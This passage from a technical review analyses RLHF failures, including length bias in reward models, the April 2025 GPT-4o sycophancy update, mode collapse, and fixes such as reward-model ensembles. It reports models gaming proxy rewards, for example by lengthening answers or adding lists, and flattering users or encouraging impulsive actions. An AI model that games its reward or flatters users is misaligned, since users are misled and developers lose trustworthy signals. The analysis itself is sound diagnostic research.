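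A preference for longer answers may be reasonable, since they can contain more information. But even a small preference can have a large effect, whatever its origin. If length were the only thing that mattered, a 55.7% win rate for longer answers would correspond to a score gap of 0.23. With β = 0.04, the value in the standard runs, the exact optimum would then multiply the odds of a longer answer by about 300.

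Even so, the labels don't fully account for what the reward models learned. Of the datasets studied, WebGPT had the weakest preference for length in its labels, but the reward model trained on it had the strongest correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most individual comparisons. Most of the high-confidence predictions, both right and wrong, favored the longer answer. Length seems to be an easy feature to learn when the other differences between answers are subtle.

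Two changes to the data help separate the possible causes. The first removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this eliminated the correlation between length and reward, and the policy trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the new reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, little better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so its main cause can't be an imbalance in how often longer answers won.

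The second change kept the original comparisons and added artificial ones, in which an answer to the right question beat an answer to a different question. The correlation with length fell on all three datasets, by about half on WebGPT, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Since the reward models could predict the original labels just as well while relying less on length, much of that reliance came from gaps in the data, which fits estimation error better than label misspecification. Reliance on other features that judges may favour, such as familiar-sounding text, could also come from either kind of error.

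Singhal and colleagues also changed PPO itself, for example by tripling the KL weight, penalizing length or leaving long answers out of training. All of these changes lowered the final reward, and some made training fail. On WebGPT, the runs that worked reduced the average length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, but every policy still wrote longer answers than its starting model. The strength of optimization affected how much longer answers became, but the reward model was the main reason they became longer.

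### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the GPT-4o update mentioned in the first section. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

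The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A simple calculation shows how changing the weights could have had this effect. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement 1 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined reward favours corrections by 0.2. With weights of 60% and 40%, it favours agreement by 0.1. If the reference policy agrees 30% of the time and β = 0.1, the exact optimum goes from agreeing 5% of the time to 54%. (OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or scores.)

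OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Offline evaluations found no serious problem, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

The user trial suggests that the ratings measured users' immediate reactions fairly well, but that these reactions were a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted. People much like those who had supplied the ratings approved of the new model. If the reward model had overrated unfamiliar answers because it had too little data, we would expect users to dislike those answers when they saw them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), supports this reading. In it, the company said that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully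 account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't have supplied the missing information.

The public record therefore best supports misspecification, both in the ratings and in the weight that OpenAI gave them, but the evidence is limited. Users in the trial may have liked the new model for other reasons, such as its more recent information. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish results from adding the changes one at a time. The commentary *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that the changes could have interacted in unexpected ways. The account also omits how strongly OpenAI optimized the combined reward, so the contribution of optimization error is unknown.

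Some of the sycophancy may not have come from the reward. OpenAI had seen that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested a similar effect by placing a short profile of an invented user before that user's question. Across 14 models, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points without further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

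The closest later parallel is OpenAI's goblin investigation, described in the first section, in which OpenAI measured the reward more directly than in its account of the GPT-4o update, which contains no comparison of scores. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI compared the scores of answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", much as Shapira and colleagues compared agreeing and correcting answers. It then stopped training with the reward that favoured these words and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 still used the words more often than GPT-5.4, but its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase doesn't show that the remedy failed.

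## Measurements of output diversity: four explanations of mode collapse

Mode collapse concerns how often a model gives each answer. Each answer may be fine on its own, so researchers can't detect mode collapse from a single answer, as they can sycophancy or excessive length. To measure it, they need many answers to the same prompt and a target distribution to compare them with.

The research offers four explanations for mode collapse. The training objective may have a narrow optimum, the labels may favour familiar text, there may be too little data, or training may amplify whichever answers are already common.

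### Measuring collapse against a target

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. They call this the collision probability:

C(p) = sum over answers y of p(y)²

With K equally likely answers, C is 1/K, so 1/C acts as an effective number of answers. The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the target's. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model is too varied.

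For example, *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when a user asks for a random weekday. If it spreads its other answers evenly over the remaining four days, C is 0.65. An even choice among five days has a C of 0.2, so R is 3.25, and the model's answers are only as varied as an even choice among about 1.5 days.

Long answers almost never match word for word, so for these Skobelev and colleagues use the average similarity of two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

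The result depends on the target. A question with one correct answer has a target C of 1, so a model that always gives that answer hasn't collapsed. For a survey question, the target could be the public's answers, but a poem has no obvious target, and researchers often compare the tuned model with its base model. The ratio also doesn't depend on which answers are common. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a model with these shares reversed still has a ratio of 1.

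### An objective with a narrow optimum

The exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), so it can be narrow even when the reward is correct. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers under this optimum:

log(π(y1) / π(y2)) = log(π_ref(y1) / π_ref(y2)) + (r(y1) − r(y2)) / β

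Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the answer with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

If one answer has a higher reward but is rarer under the reference policy, β determines which answer dominates after tuning. In one of the paper's examples, the reference policy gives an answer with reward 0.75 6.7 times as often as an answer with reward 1. Counting only these two, the better answer makes up 20% of outputs at β = 0.5, 44% at β = 0.15, 65% at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05. Both answers stay common only within a limited range of β.

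The same effect can silence a minority when people disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, where the policy almost entirely disregards minority preferences although the reward model represents them perfectly. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give a simple formula for two answers. If a share p of people prefer answer y, then

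π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

With Bradley-Terry scores, the exact solution raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the power 1/β. With an even reference policy and β = 0.1, a 60% majority has odds of 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, so the majority's answer makes up 98% of outputs. For an 80% majority, the share is 99.9999%. For a 51% majority, it is 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1.

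Both papers propose new objectives. The KL divergence equals a cross-entropy minus the policy's entropy. The cross-entropy is high when the policy gives answers that are rare under the reference policy, and the entropy measures how varied the policy's answers are. Slocum and colleagues weight the two parts separately, with α for the entropy and β for the cross-entropy. Xiao and colleagues drop the reference policy and add only the entropy to the reward. The table applies these formulas to an invented case in which 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, but the reference policy names apples only 10% of the time.

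| Objective | Share of apples at the exact optimum |
| --- | --- |
| Standard, β = 1 | 21% |
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 99.8% |
| Slocum and colleagues, α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 65% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 70% |

With the standard objective, a large β preserves the reference policy's bias, and a small β exaggerates the majority preference. Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing the KL divergence with other members of a broad family of divergences doesn't remove the bias.

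They then trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B with a variant of their objective adapted to natural text, and measured the KL divergence between each trained model and the preferences its reward model implied. The divergence was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with the variant for Llama-2-7B, and 1.16 and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The standard objective therefore accounts for part of the mismatch. The rest may come from imperfect training or from the adaptation to natural text.

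GX-Chen and colleagues tested a case with two equally good answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either answer and 0 for anything else. With the standard objective, all but one run ended up giving only one answer, usually "1", which the starting model already gave more often.

A narrow optimum doesn't fully explain this result. When two answers have equal rewards, the exact optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio between them, whatever the value of β. If the reference policy gave "1" three times as often as "2", the optimum would still give "2" a quarter of the time. The optimum also can't explain the runs that settled on "2", so something in training must have contributed.

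GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy adds a bonus to the rewards of rarer good answers, just large enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. With it, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. The benefit was less clear when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.0 before training, 3.9 after ordinary training, and 4.1 to 4.6 with the two versions of the remedy. A separate measure of variety in meaning fell after ordinary training and didn't recover with the remedy.

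### Is a narrow optimum an error?

Suppose 60% of judges choose A over B, and the tuned policy gives A 98% of the time. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on why the judges disagreed. If A is better and the 40% who chose B made mistakes, this is the result the developer wanted. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that overweighting the majority can then remove noise, as a majority vote does. In hh-rlhf, the dataset they trained on, judges disagree 37% of the time, and much of this disagreement may be random. Their method worked best with settings between standard preference tuning and an exact match to people's preferences.

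But if 40% of users really prefer B, or if everyone is happy with either answer, the policy has lost something valuable. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. A writer with hardly any preference between them would use both, but the optimal policy would use one nearly every time.

The three-way split doesn't detect this loss because it measures policies by V, which includes the KL penalty with the developer's own β. If the reward is correct and β = 0.1, the policy that gives A 98% of the time is π_true, so all three error terms are zero. If V instead gives the penalty a weight of 1, the best policy gives A 60% of the time, and the 98% policy has a V 0.43 lower.

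When the developer wanted variety, this collapse is best described as a misspecified objective. It fits the general definition of misspecification because the loss would remain even with unlimited comparisons and perfect training. But the error is in the rule for turning scores into a policy, not in the labels or the models, and more exact training would make the collapse worse.

### Labels that favour familiar text

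When several answers are equally good, a correct reward leaves the reference policy's ratios between them unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that real labels break such ties in favour of the most familiar answer. They call this typicality bias and describe the learned reward as

r(x, y) = true quality + α log π_ref(y|x)

(This α is unrelated to the entropy weight.) The log-probability under a base model serves as a measure of how typical a text is. Substituting this reward into the exact solution gives

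π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If α is positive, the exponent is above 1, so common answers become more common even among answers of equal quality.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, and the researchers compared their helpfulness ratings. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

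They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The base model assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. Not all of these judgements came from people. GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, for example.

The data therefore show that judges tend to choose typical text, but this needn't be a bias. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or fluency, and typical text may be easier to read. If so, part of α reflects something people want.

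For long answers, the measured bias also causes much less collapse than Zhang and colleagues' formula for the tuned policy seems to imply. They estimated α from the *average* log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Suppose a reference policy chooses among four equally good jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Inserting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 directly gives an exponent of 6.7, which raises the most common joke to 87%. But if each joke is 20 tokens long, the weight on the whole joke's log-probability is 0.57/20, so the exponent is about 1.3 and the most common joke rises only to 44%. A smaller β would strengthen the effect.

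Some of the collapse also happens before any preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3 70B, on a scale where 100% means the poems have nothing in common. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and to 10.8% after DPO. Biased comparisons can't explain the first, larger drop. West and Potts's random-number test, described in the first section, showed a similar shift after instruction tuning alone.

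Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for a single answer. With this method, Tulu's poems after DPO kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states this way, its stated probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text (a KL divergence of 0.12).

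For some tasks, asking for a list increases diversity almost as much as asking for a list with probabilities. People rated the variety of pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.83 when the model wrote one joke at a time, 2.93 when it wrote five at once, and 3.01 when it also gave probabilities. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems and stories than for jokes.

The prompting remedy shows that the tuned model can still produce varied answers. It provides little evidence about why the model stopped giving them, because the same prompt could help whether the cause was the labels, the objective or the training run. A more direct test would be to remove the preference for typical text from the comparisons, retrain the policy, and measure how much variety returned.

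### Too little data

Skobelev and colleagues ask whether collapse could simply result from learning a distribution from a limited sample. Let p be the target distribution, q a fitted model's distribution, and b the average of q − p over many repetitions with new data. Then

average C(q) − C(p) = variance of q + sum of b² + 2 × sum of p × b

Variance here means the sum of the variances of the answers' probabilities. The first two terms can't be negative, so they push towards collapse. The last term can have either sign.

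Suppose a model learns to name weekdays by copying the frequencies in a sample of ten answers. If the true distribution is even, the model is right on average, so b is zero. But each sample contains some days more often than others by chance, which raises the average C from 0.2 to 0.28. Now suppose the target gives one day 80% of the time, while an untrained model gives every day equally often. The last term is then −0.9, which outweighs the sum of b² (0.45), so the model is too varied.

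They also prove that the gap between C(q) and C(p) is at most the square root of KL(p, q), so a divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1. The proof treats two independent answers as a single draw, which doubles the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any event, including the event that the two answers match, can differ between the two distributions. The bound is less useful for long answers because the KL divergence adds up over tokens, and once the total exceeds 1, the bound no longer limits the gap.

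Three experiments tested these results:

- On two artificial languages with known probabilities, the researchers trained 10,000 small models per language. Models that started from random weights were too varied with the smallest samples and too repetitive with most larger ones. Models that started out favouring a few common words were too repetitive, and with only 500 training sequences their average ratio was about 4.5.
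- On three large opinion surveys, they trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to imitate respondents. Three models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth started close to 1, but small datasets made it worse, with a ratio as high as 2.2. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratios of all four stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey.
- On programming problems, they compared the structure of the models' programs with that of human solutions. The two Qwen models were too varied at first and the two Gemma models too repetitive. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level.

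All three experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates samples from the target. With unlimited data, its exact optimum is the target itself, so more data should remove the collapse. Preference tuning has a different optimum. For this case, Skobelev and colleagues write the gap as

average C(π_trained) − C(p) = [average C(π_trained) − C(π_opt)] + [C(π_opt) − C(p)]

where π_opt is the exact optimum for the reward that unlimited comparisons would give. The first bracket combines estimation error, optimization error and the policy's limited capacity, and the second is the effect of the objective. The equation holds automatically, because C(π_opt) cancels. Skobelev and colleagues call it "an accounting identity" and didn't test it on a preference-tuned model, so their experiments don't show that more comparisons would restore variety.

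A calculation suggests that limited data could matter in preference tuning too, in both directions. Suppose a prompt has two answers that the reference policy gives equally often, and β = 0.1. The table gives C for three policies: one that matches the judges' shares, the exact optimum for unlimited comparisons, and the exact optimum for a finite number of comparisons, with C for the last averaged over many samples.

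| Judges' split | Matching the judges | Unlimited comparisons | 20 comparisons | 2,000 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 60–40 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

When the judges like both answers equally, a small sample usually favours one by chance, and the small β makes the policy give that answer almost every time. More comparisons remove almost all of this collapse. When a real majority prefers one answer, the optimal policy is already narrow. A small sample sometimes hides the majority, which makes the policy slightly more varied on average, but in 13% of samples the policy favours the wrong answer. In this case, more comparisons make the policy less varied.

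### Training that amplifies common answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how answers' probabilities change during training. They assume that the policy has a separate adjustable score for every answer, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward without a KL penalty. The ratio of two answers' probabilities then changes at the rate

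d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where a_i is the reward of answer i minus the policy's current average reward. An answer's own probability multiplies its update, so an answer that is already common grows faster than an equally good but rarer one.

Suppose A and B both have a reward of 1, and a bad answer has a reward of 0. Solving the equation gives the following shares as training removes the bad answer:

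| Stage of training | A | B | Bad answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Bad answer at 1% | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| Bad answer at 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |

The policy moves towards A even though B is just as good. Every mixture of A and B has the same average reward, so in this case the objective doesn't favour A, and the collapse comes from the path that training takes. Sinha and colleagues conclude instead that the objective makes collapse inevitable. The objective would cause the collapse if A had a higher reward than B, since without a penalty its optimum is to give only the best answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had already pointed out that maximizing reward alone leads to such a degenerate policy.

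With a KL penalty, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out, the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy does. That probability could be as small as one in 10⁴³, so collapse is still possible in practice. But in the example with A and B, the penalized optimum keeps their original ratio of 5 to 3. If training with a penalty ended with 90% A and 10% B, the departure from that ratio would be optimization error.

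Sinha and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small grid in which 35 paths lead to outcome A and 7 to outcome B, with equal rewards. They trained a policy with a bonus for variety, using GRPO, a relative of PPO described in the section on training methods. The policy reached both outcomes early in training but ended up reaching A nearly 100% of the time. If the bonus measured variety over whole paths, the exact optimum would use all 42 paths equally and reach A 83% of the time. The gap between 83% and nearly 100% is consistent with an effect of training.

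Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, which they estimate from its frequency in a group of samples. This cancels the multiplier in the update, so training can settle at a policy that gives each answer with probability proportional to its reward. They tested it on three sets of reasoning problems with many valid solutions and measured the share of those solutions that the trained model found.

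| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These large improvements don't establish that training dynamics caused the original collapse, because the remedy also changes the optimum. The original optimum preserves the reference policy's ratios among valid solutions, and the new one favours a more even spread. The experiments also involved no human preferences, since a program could check the answers. The method needs answers that recur within a group, and free-text answers to a chat prompt rarely match.

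### An experiment to separate the four

Changing β can't show which explanation is right, because raising it reduces the harm from a narrow optimum, typicality bias and chance errors in the reward, and also limits how far training can drift.

A better experiment would use prompts with a short list of possible answers, such as the names of ten cities, and simulated judges with known preferences. Researchers could then calculate exact optima instead of relying on training. The four policies from the three-way split, together with a target p, divide the collapse into four parts:

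- the objective: C(π_true) − C(p)
- the labels: C(π_labels) − C(π_true)
- limited data: C(π_fit) − C(π_labels)
- training: C(π_trained) − C(π_fit)

To isolate the effect of typicality bias, the judges would label the same pairs with and without an added preference for typical text, and the reward model would need enough capacity to fit both sets of labels. The researchers would draw many samples of comparisons and train several policies on each sample, using different random seeds. As with the losses in the three-way split, the size of each part would depend on the order in which the researchers introduced the errors.

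The answer that takes over also helps identify the cause of collapse. If the cause is a narrow optimum with a small β, it should be the answer with the highest true reward in every run. If the cause is limited data, it should change with the sample of comparisons but stay the same across seeds. If it changes between seeds with the same reward, training is responsible. Typicality bias and training dynamics are harder to tell apart this way, because both tend to favour the answer that was most common at the start. Training on the correct reward would separate them, since only the training effect would remain.

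For open-ended text, researchers could group answers by meaning and estimate the exact optimum by reweighting samples. Reweighting is least reliable when β is small, which is also when the optimum is most likely to be narrow.

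## What trials of fixes reveal about the cause

If a fix acts on one kind of error and the failure shrinks, that error was probably part of the cause. But researchers usually test fixes to improve a model rather than to diagnose a failure, so their fixes often change several things at once.

### Combining several reward models

When limited data leave a reward model's scores uncertain, a second model trained with a different random seed will make somewhat different mistakes. An ensemble combines the scores of several such models. If one model overrates a strange answer by chance, the others may not. But a bias in the labels affects all the models alike, so combining their scores won't remove it.

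Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores:

- the mean;
- the worst case, which is the lowest score from any member;
- an uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose four of five ensemble members score a strange answer 0 and the fifth scores it 3, while all five score an ordinary answer 0.5. Ranking by mean score selects the strange answer, 0.6 to 0.5. Ranking by lowest score selects the ordinary answer, 0.5 to 0, and so does ranking by uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5, by 0.5 to −0.12.

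The trial used the gold-reward design, with a 7-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same comparisons with different seeds. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-12,500, the ensembles' final gold reward exceeded the single-model average by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the members' scores still led to over-optimization, but the two cautious rules did not. Random label errors make a reward model harder to estimate, so if ensembles reduce estimation error, we would expect them to help more when labels are noisy.

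However, all five members saw the same comparisons. If a bad answer won 13 of its 16 comparisons by luck, every member learned from the same 13 wins. Suppose the error in an answer's score has a part that all members share, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an independent part for each member, with a standard deviation of 1. A single model's error then has a standard deviation of 1.12. Averaging five models reduces it to 0.67, but no number of models can bring it below 0.5. So if an ensemble works, that points to estimation error, but estimation error could still be the cause if it fails.

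### Mistakes that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models were all about equally accurate (71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). Yet two models with different pretraining chose a different best-of-16 answer more than half the time, so the comparisons had left much of the reward undetermined.

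Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so the lowest or median score across ensemble members isn't meaningful by itself. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero, so that members' scores could be combined.

In a best-of-N test on summarization, the summaries picked by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. These wins were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of the ensemble members' mistakes. PaLM 2, which had not seen the comparisons, also rated the ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more reward hacking after PPO.

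More varied members also seem to help in ensembles that use less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring heads on one shared network, which reduced over-optimization compared with a single head. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles of small adapters, which change the network's internal computations, did better against reward hacking than ensembles of heads alone.

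Some reward hacking persisted even with ensembles of separately pretrained reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%. Training for better summaries doubled their length and the amount of text copied from the original post. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out more of the numbers.

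An error that remains after averaging doesn't necessarily come from the labels. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the judges showed no overall preference for them, though we can't tell from these totals whether they preferred lists among answers of equal quality. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved so far from the training data that all members of the ensemble extrapolated in the same wrong way. If so, adding comparisons of list-heavy answers could correct the error. Length is more plausibly a bias in the labels, because the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones.

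### Policies trained on separate parts of the data

PEPO, Barla and colleagues' pessimistic version of DPO, splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each, so that the policies don't all learn from the same unlucky sample. Each policy is a small adapter on a shared model. A change to the DPO loss makes the estimated reward gap slightly smaller for a given win rate. Apart from a correction for each prompt, the final probability of an answer is proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it.

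Suppose one policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them with probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. The lowest values are 60%, 10% and 10%, which add up to 80%. Dividing each by this total gives 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. A gains probability because the policies agree on it, while B and C each fall from an average of 20%. To sample from this distribution, PEPO can draw an answer from one policy and keep it with a probability equal to the lowest value divided by that policy's own. Here it would keep 80% of draws. It would reject most draws if the policies agreed on very little, so the main experiments applied the rule token by token instead.

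Barla and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against the starting models. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes over the data and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. The table gives each method's best result. χ²PO adds a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the last method in the table adds a loss for imitating example answers.

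| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

A small simulation with three answers gives clearer evidence about the cause. The best answer made up 93% of the compared answers, so the other two were poorly covered. When the reference policy matched the data's proportions, PEPO and χ²PO both beat DPO. Barla and colleagues then used a reference policy that gave one of the worse answers 99.95% of the time. χ²PO failed as well, because it treated the best answer as uncertain even though the judges had compared it often. PEPO still found the best answer. The simulated judges favoured that answer and the policies could take any form, so DPO's failure came from the poorly covered answers.

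The language-model results are harder to attribute to pessimism. For a single prompt with 20 possible answers and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires 32 policies, but three worked best in a simulation of that size. With more policies, each one learns from less data. Barla and colleagues also tried a variant that subtracts η times the standard deviation of the policies' probabilities from their average. Their proof requires η = √(L − 1) for L policies, or 1.41 for three, but a value such as 0.1 worked better. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging. Comparing PEPO with a plain average of the same policies would show how much.

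### Less noise under a wrong preference model

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* proposes a fix that, in theory, acts on estimation error alone. Its main theorem splits the expected loss in true reward, for a policy fitted to n comparisons, into

loss with unlimited comparisons + loss from the variance of the fit + smaller terms

Misspecification causes the first part, and it stays the same. The method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), shrinks the second part. Developers first train a richer preference model, which need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the ordinary reward model or DPO policy on

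loss on the real labels − predicted loss on the same pairs + predicted loss on new pairs

The richer model makes both predictions, and the reference policy generates the new pairs. If the reference policy also generated the original pairs, the two predictions have the same average, so they cancel over many samples. In any one sample, their difference corrects for pairs that happen to be too common or too rare.

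This correction is useful mainly when the preference model is wrong. According to the theorem, it has no benefit in large samples if the model is correct. In the earlier example of judges who disagreed about X, Y and Z, the fitted gap between X and Z was 1.6 or 1.05, depending on which pairs the judges saw. With a misspecified model, then, a chance difference in the mix of pairs shifts the scores. Misspecification can therefore add to estimation error by making the fit noisier as well as biased.

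On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, GPT-4o mini preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's about 80% of the time. VRPO used a different loss function from standard DPO in this test, but DPO with that loss did worse than standard DPO, so the loss function doesn't explain the gain. On Reddit summaries the gain was modest. The paper suggests this is because the reference model had learned only from preferred summaries and so didn't match the source of the pairs.

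In a control experiment on film reviews, simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so VRPO should have had little advantage over DPO. It still did better, even when its "richer" model was DPO's own implicit reward. The paper's tentative explanation is that DPO had estimated the preferences poorly. Whatever the reason, part of VRPO's benefit on real data may also come from something other than the variance in the theorem. Repeating the comparison with more data would help test this, since the variance part of the loss should shrink in proportion to 1/n.

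### New labels, or old labels with new weights

The usual remedy for poor coverage is iterated RLHF, in which judges compare each new policy's answers and developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Claude and the Llama series among the systems that have used it. But each round usually increases both the amount of data and its relevance, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

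*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) avoids this problem by reusing the old comparisons. The method weights each pair by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. The number and quality of the labels stay the same, and only their relative importance changes.

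Giving more weight to comparisons between the kinds of answers the policy now writes helps when a reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 words have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5, but the reward model can only fit a straight line to them. If most comparisons are between 100 and 200 words, it learns that longer is better. Once the policy writes mostly 200 and 300 words, comparisons between these lengths should count most, and the line should slope down. A model that could express the true reward would need no weights, given enough comparisons of each length. Ackermann and colleagues describe over-optimization as a change in the answers combined with model misspecification. If their method works for the reason they give, an overly simple reward model is part of the cause, not just a lack of labels.

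In a gold-reward trial on Reddit summaries, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the dataset's own summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% of the time with a method that retrains the reward model with new weights, averaged over three seeds. But the method also measures KL divergence from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one round of retraining raised it only to 68.6%, and a second raised it to 71.7%. About two-thirds of the total gain in these runs therefore required no change to the reward model.

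The weights were also very mild. Full weights would have been too noisy, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that is a million times more likely under the current policy than under the earlier one then counts less than 2% more than a pair that is equally likely under both. Powers up to 0.03 gave similar results, with no clear trend. Retraining the reward model without weights would show whether the benefit came from better coverage or from training the policy against a second, slightly different reward model.

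With DPO, training on new answers can improve results more than extra rounds of training alone. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* compared repeated DPO on improved answers with a version that updated the reference policy each round but kept the original data. The version with the original data had a lower win rate on unfamiliar prompts. The new answers were both better and more relevant, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

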